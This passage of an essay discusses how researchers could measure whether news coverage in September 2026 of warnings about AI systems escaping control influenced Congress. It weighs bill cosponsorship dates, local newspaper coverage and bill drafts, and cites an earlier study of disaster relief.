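Congress passed no law, but that is weak evidence that coverage had no effect. If a federal AI safety law had a 2 percent chance of passing between September and December without the coverage and a 6 percent chance with it, the coverage would have tripled the chance, yet there would still be no law in 94 cases out of 100. To detect an effect of that size from laws alone, researchers would need to study many such episodes, including the forgotten ones in which a warning made headlines and nothing followed.

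Smaller steps are easier to measure. For example, Congress records the date when each member adds their name to a bill. If the kill-switch bill went from 10 supporters on September 7 to 40 a week later, while a bill on AI and copyright went from 10 to 12, the kill-switch bill would have gained 28 more supporters than the other. That difference would show that something that week made members more interested in AI systems that escape control, not just in AI generally or in appearing active before an election. It would not show whether the cause was Coxon, the proof or another report about rogue agents.

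Separating the effect of press coverage from other explanations requires coverage that varies for reasons unrelated to the danger. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used such variation to study the American response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send help when a disaster happened at the same time as other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't change how much damage an earthquake does, so the most likely explanation is that officials responded to the news coverage. This is better evidence that press attention matters than any so far about AI. But officials can send relief within days and few people object, whereas a law on AI has to get through committees and overcome opposition from lobbyists and a president who calls the danger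 a hoax.

A similar study of September 2026 could use local newspapers. Every member of Congress could read Coxon's post at the same moment, but a storm or a plant closure kept the story off some front pages. If members from places with less coverage were slower to support a bill, after allowing for their party and earlier views on AI, the newspapers probably influenced them beyond the effect of the post. If there was no difference, members may have got the story from X instead.

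The drafts of the Cruz and Klobuchar bill would also be useful, because they would show what changed and when. If a version from August already includes the power to block a model's release, that provision did not come from Coxon or the reporters who covered him. Researchers should ask the aide who added it what coverage they had read if it first appears on September 10.
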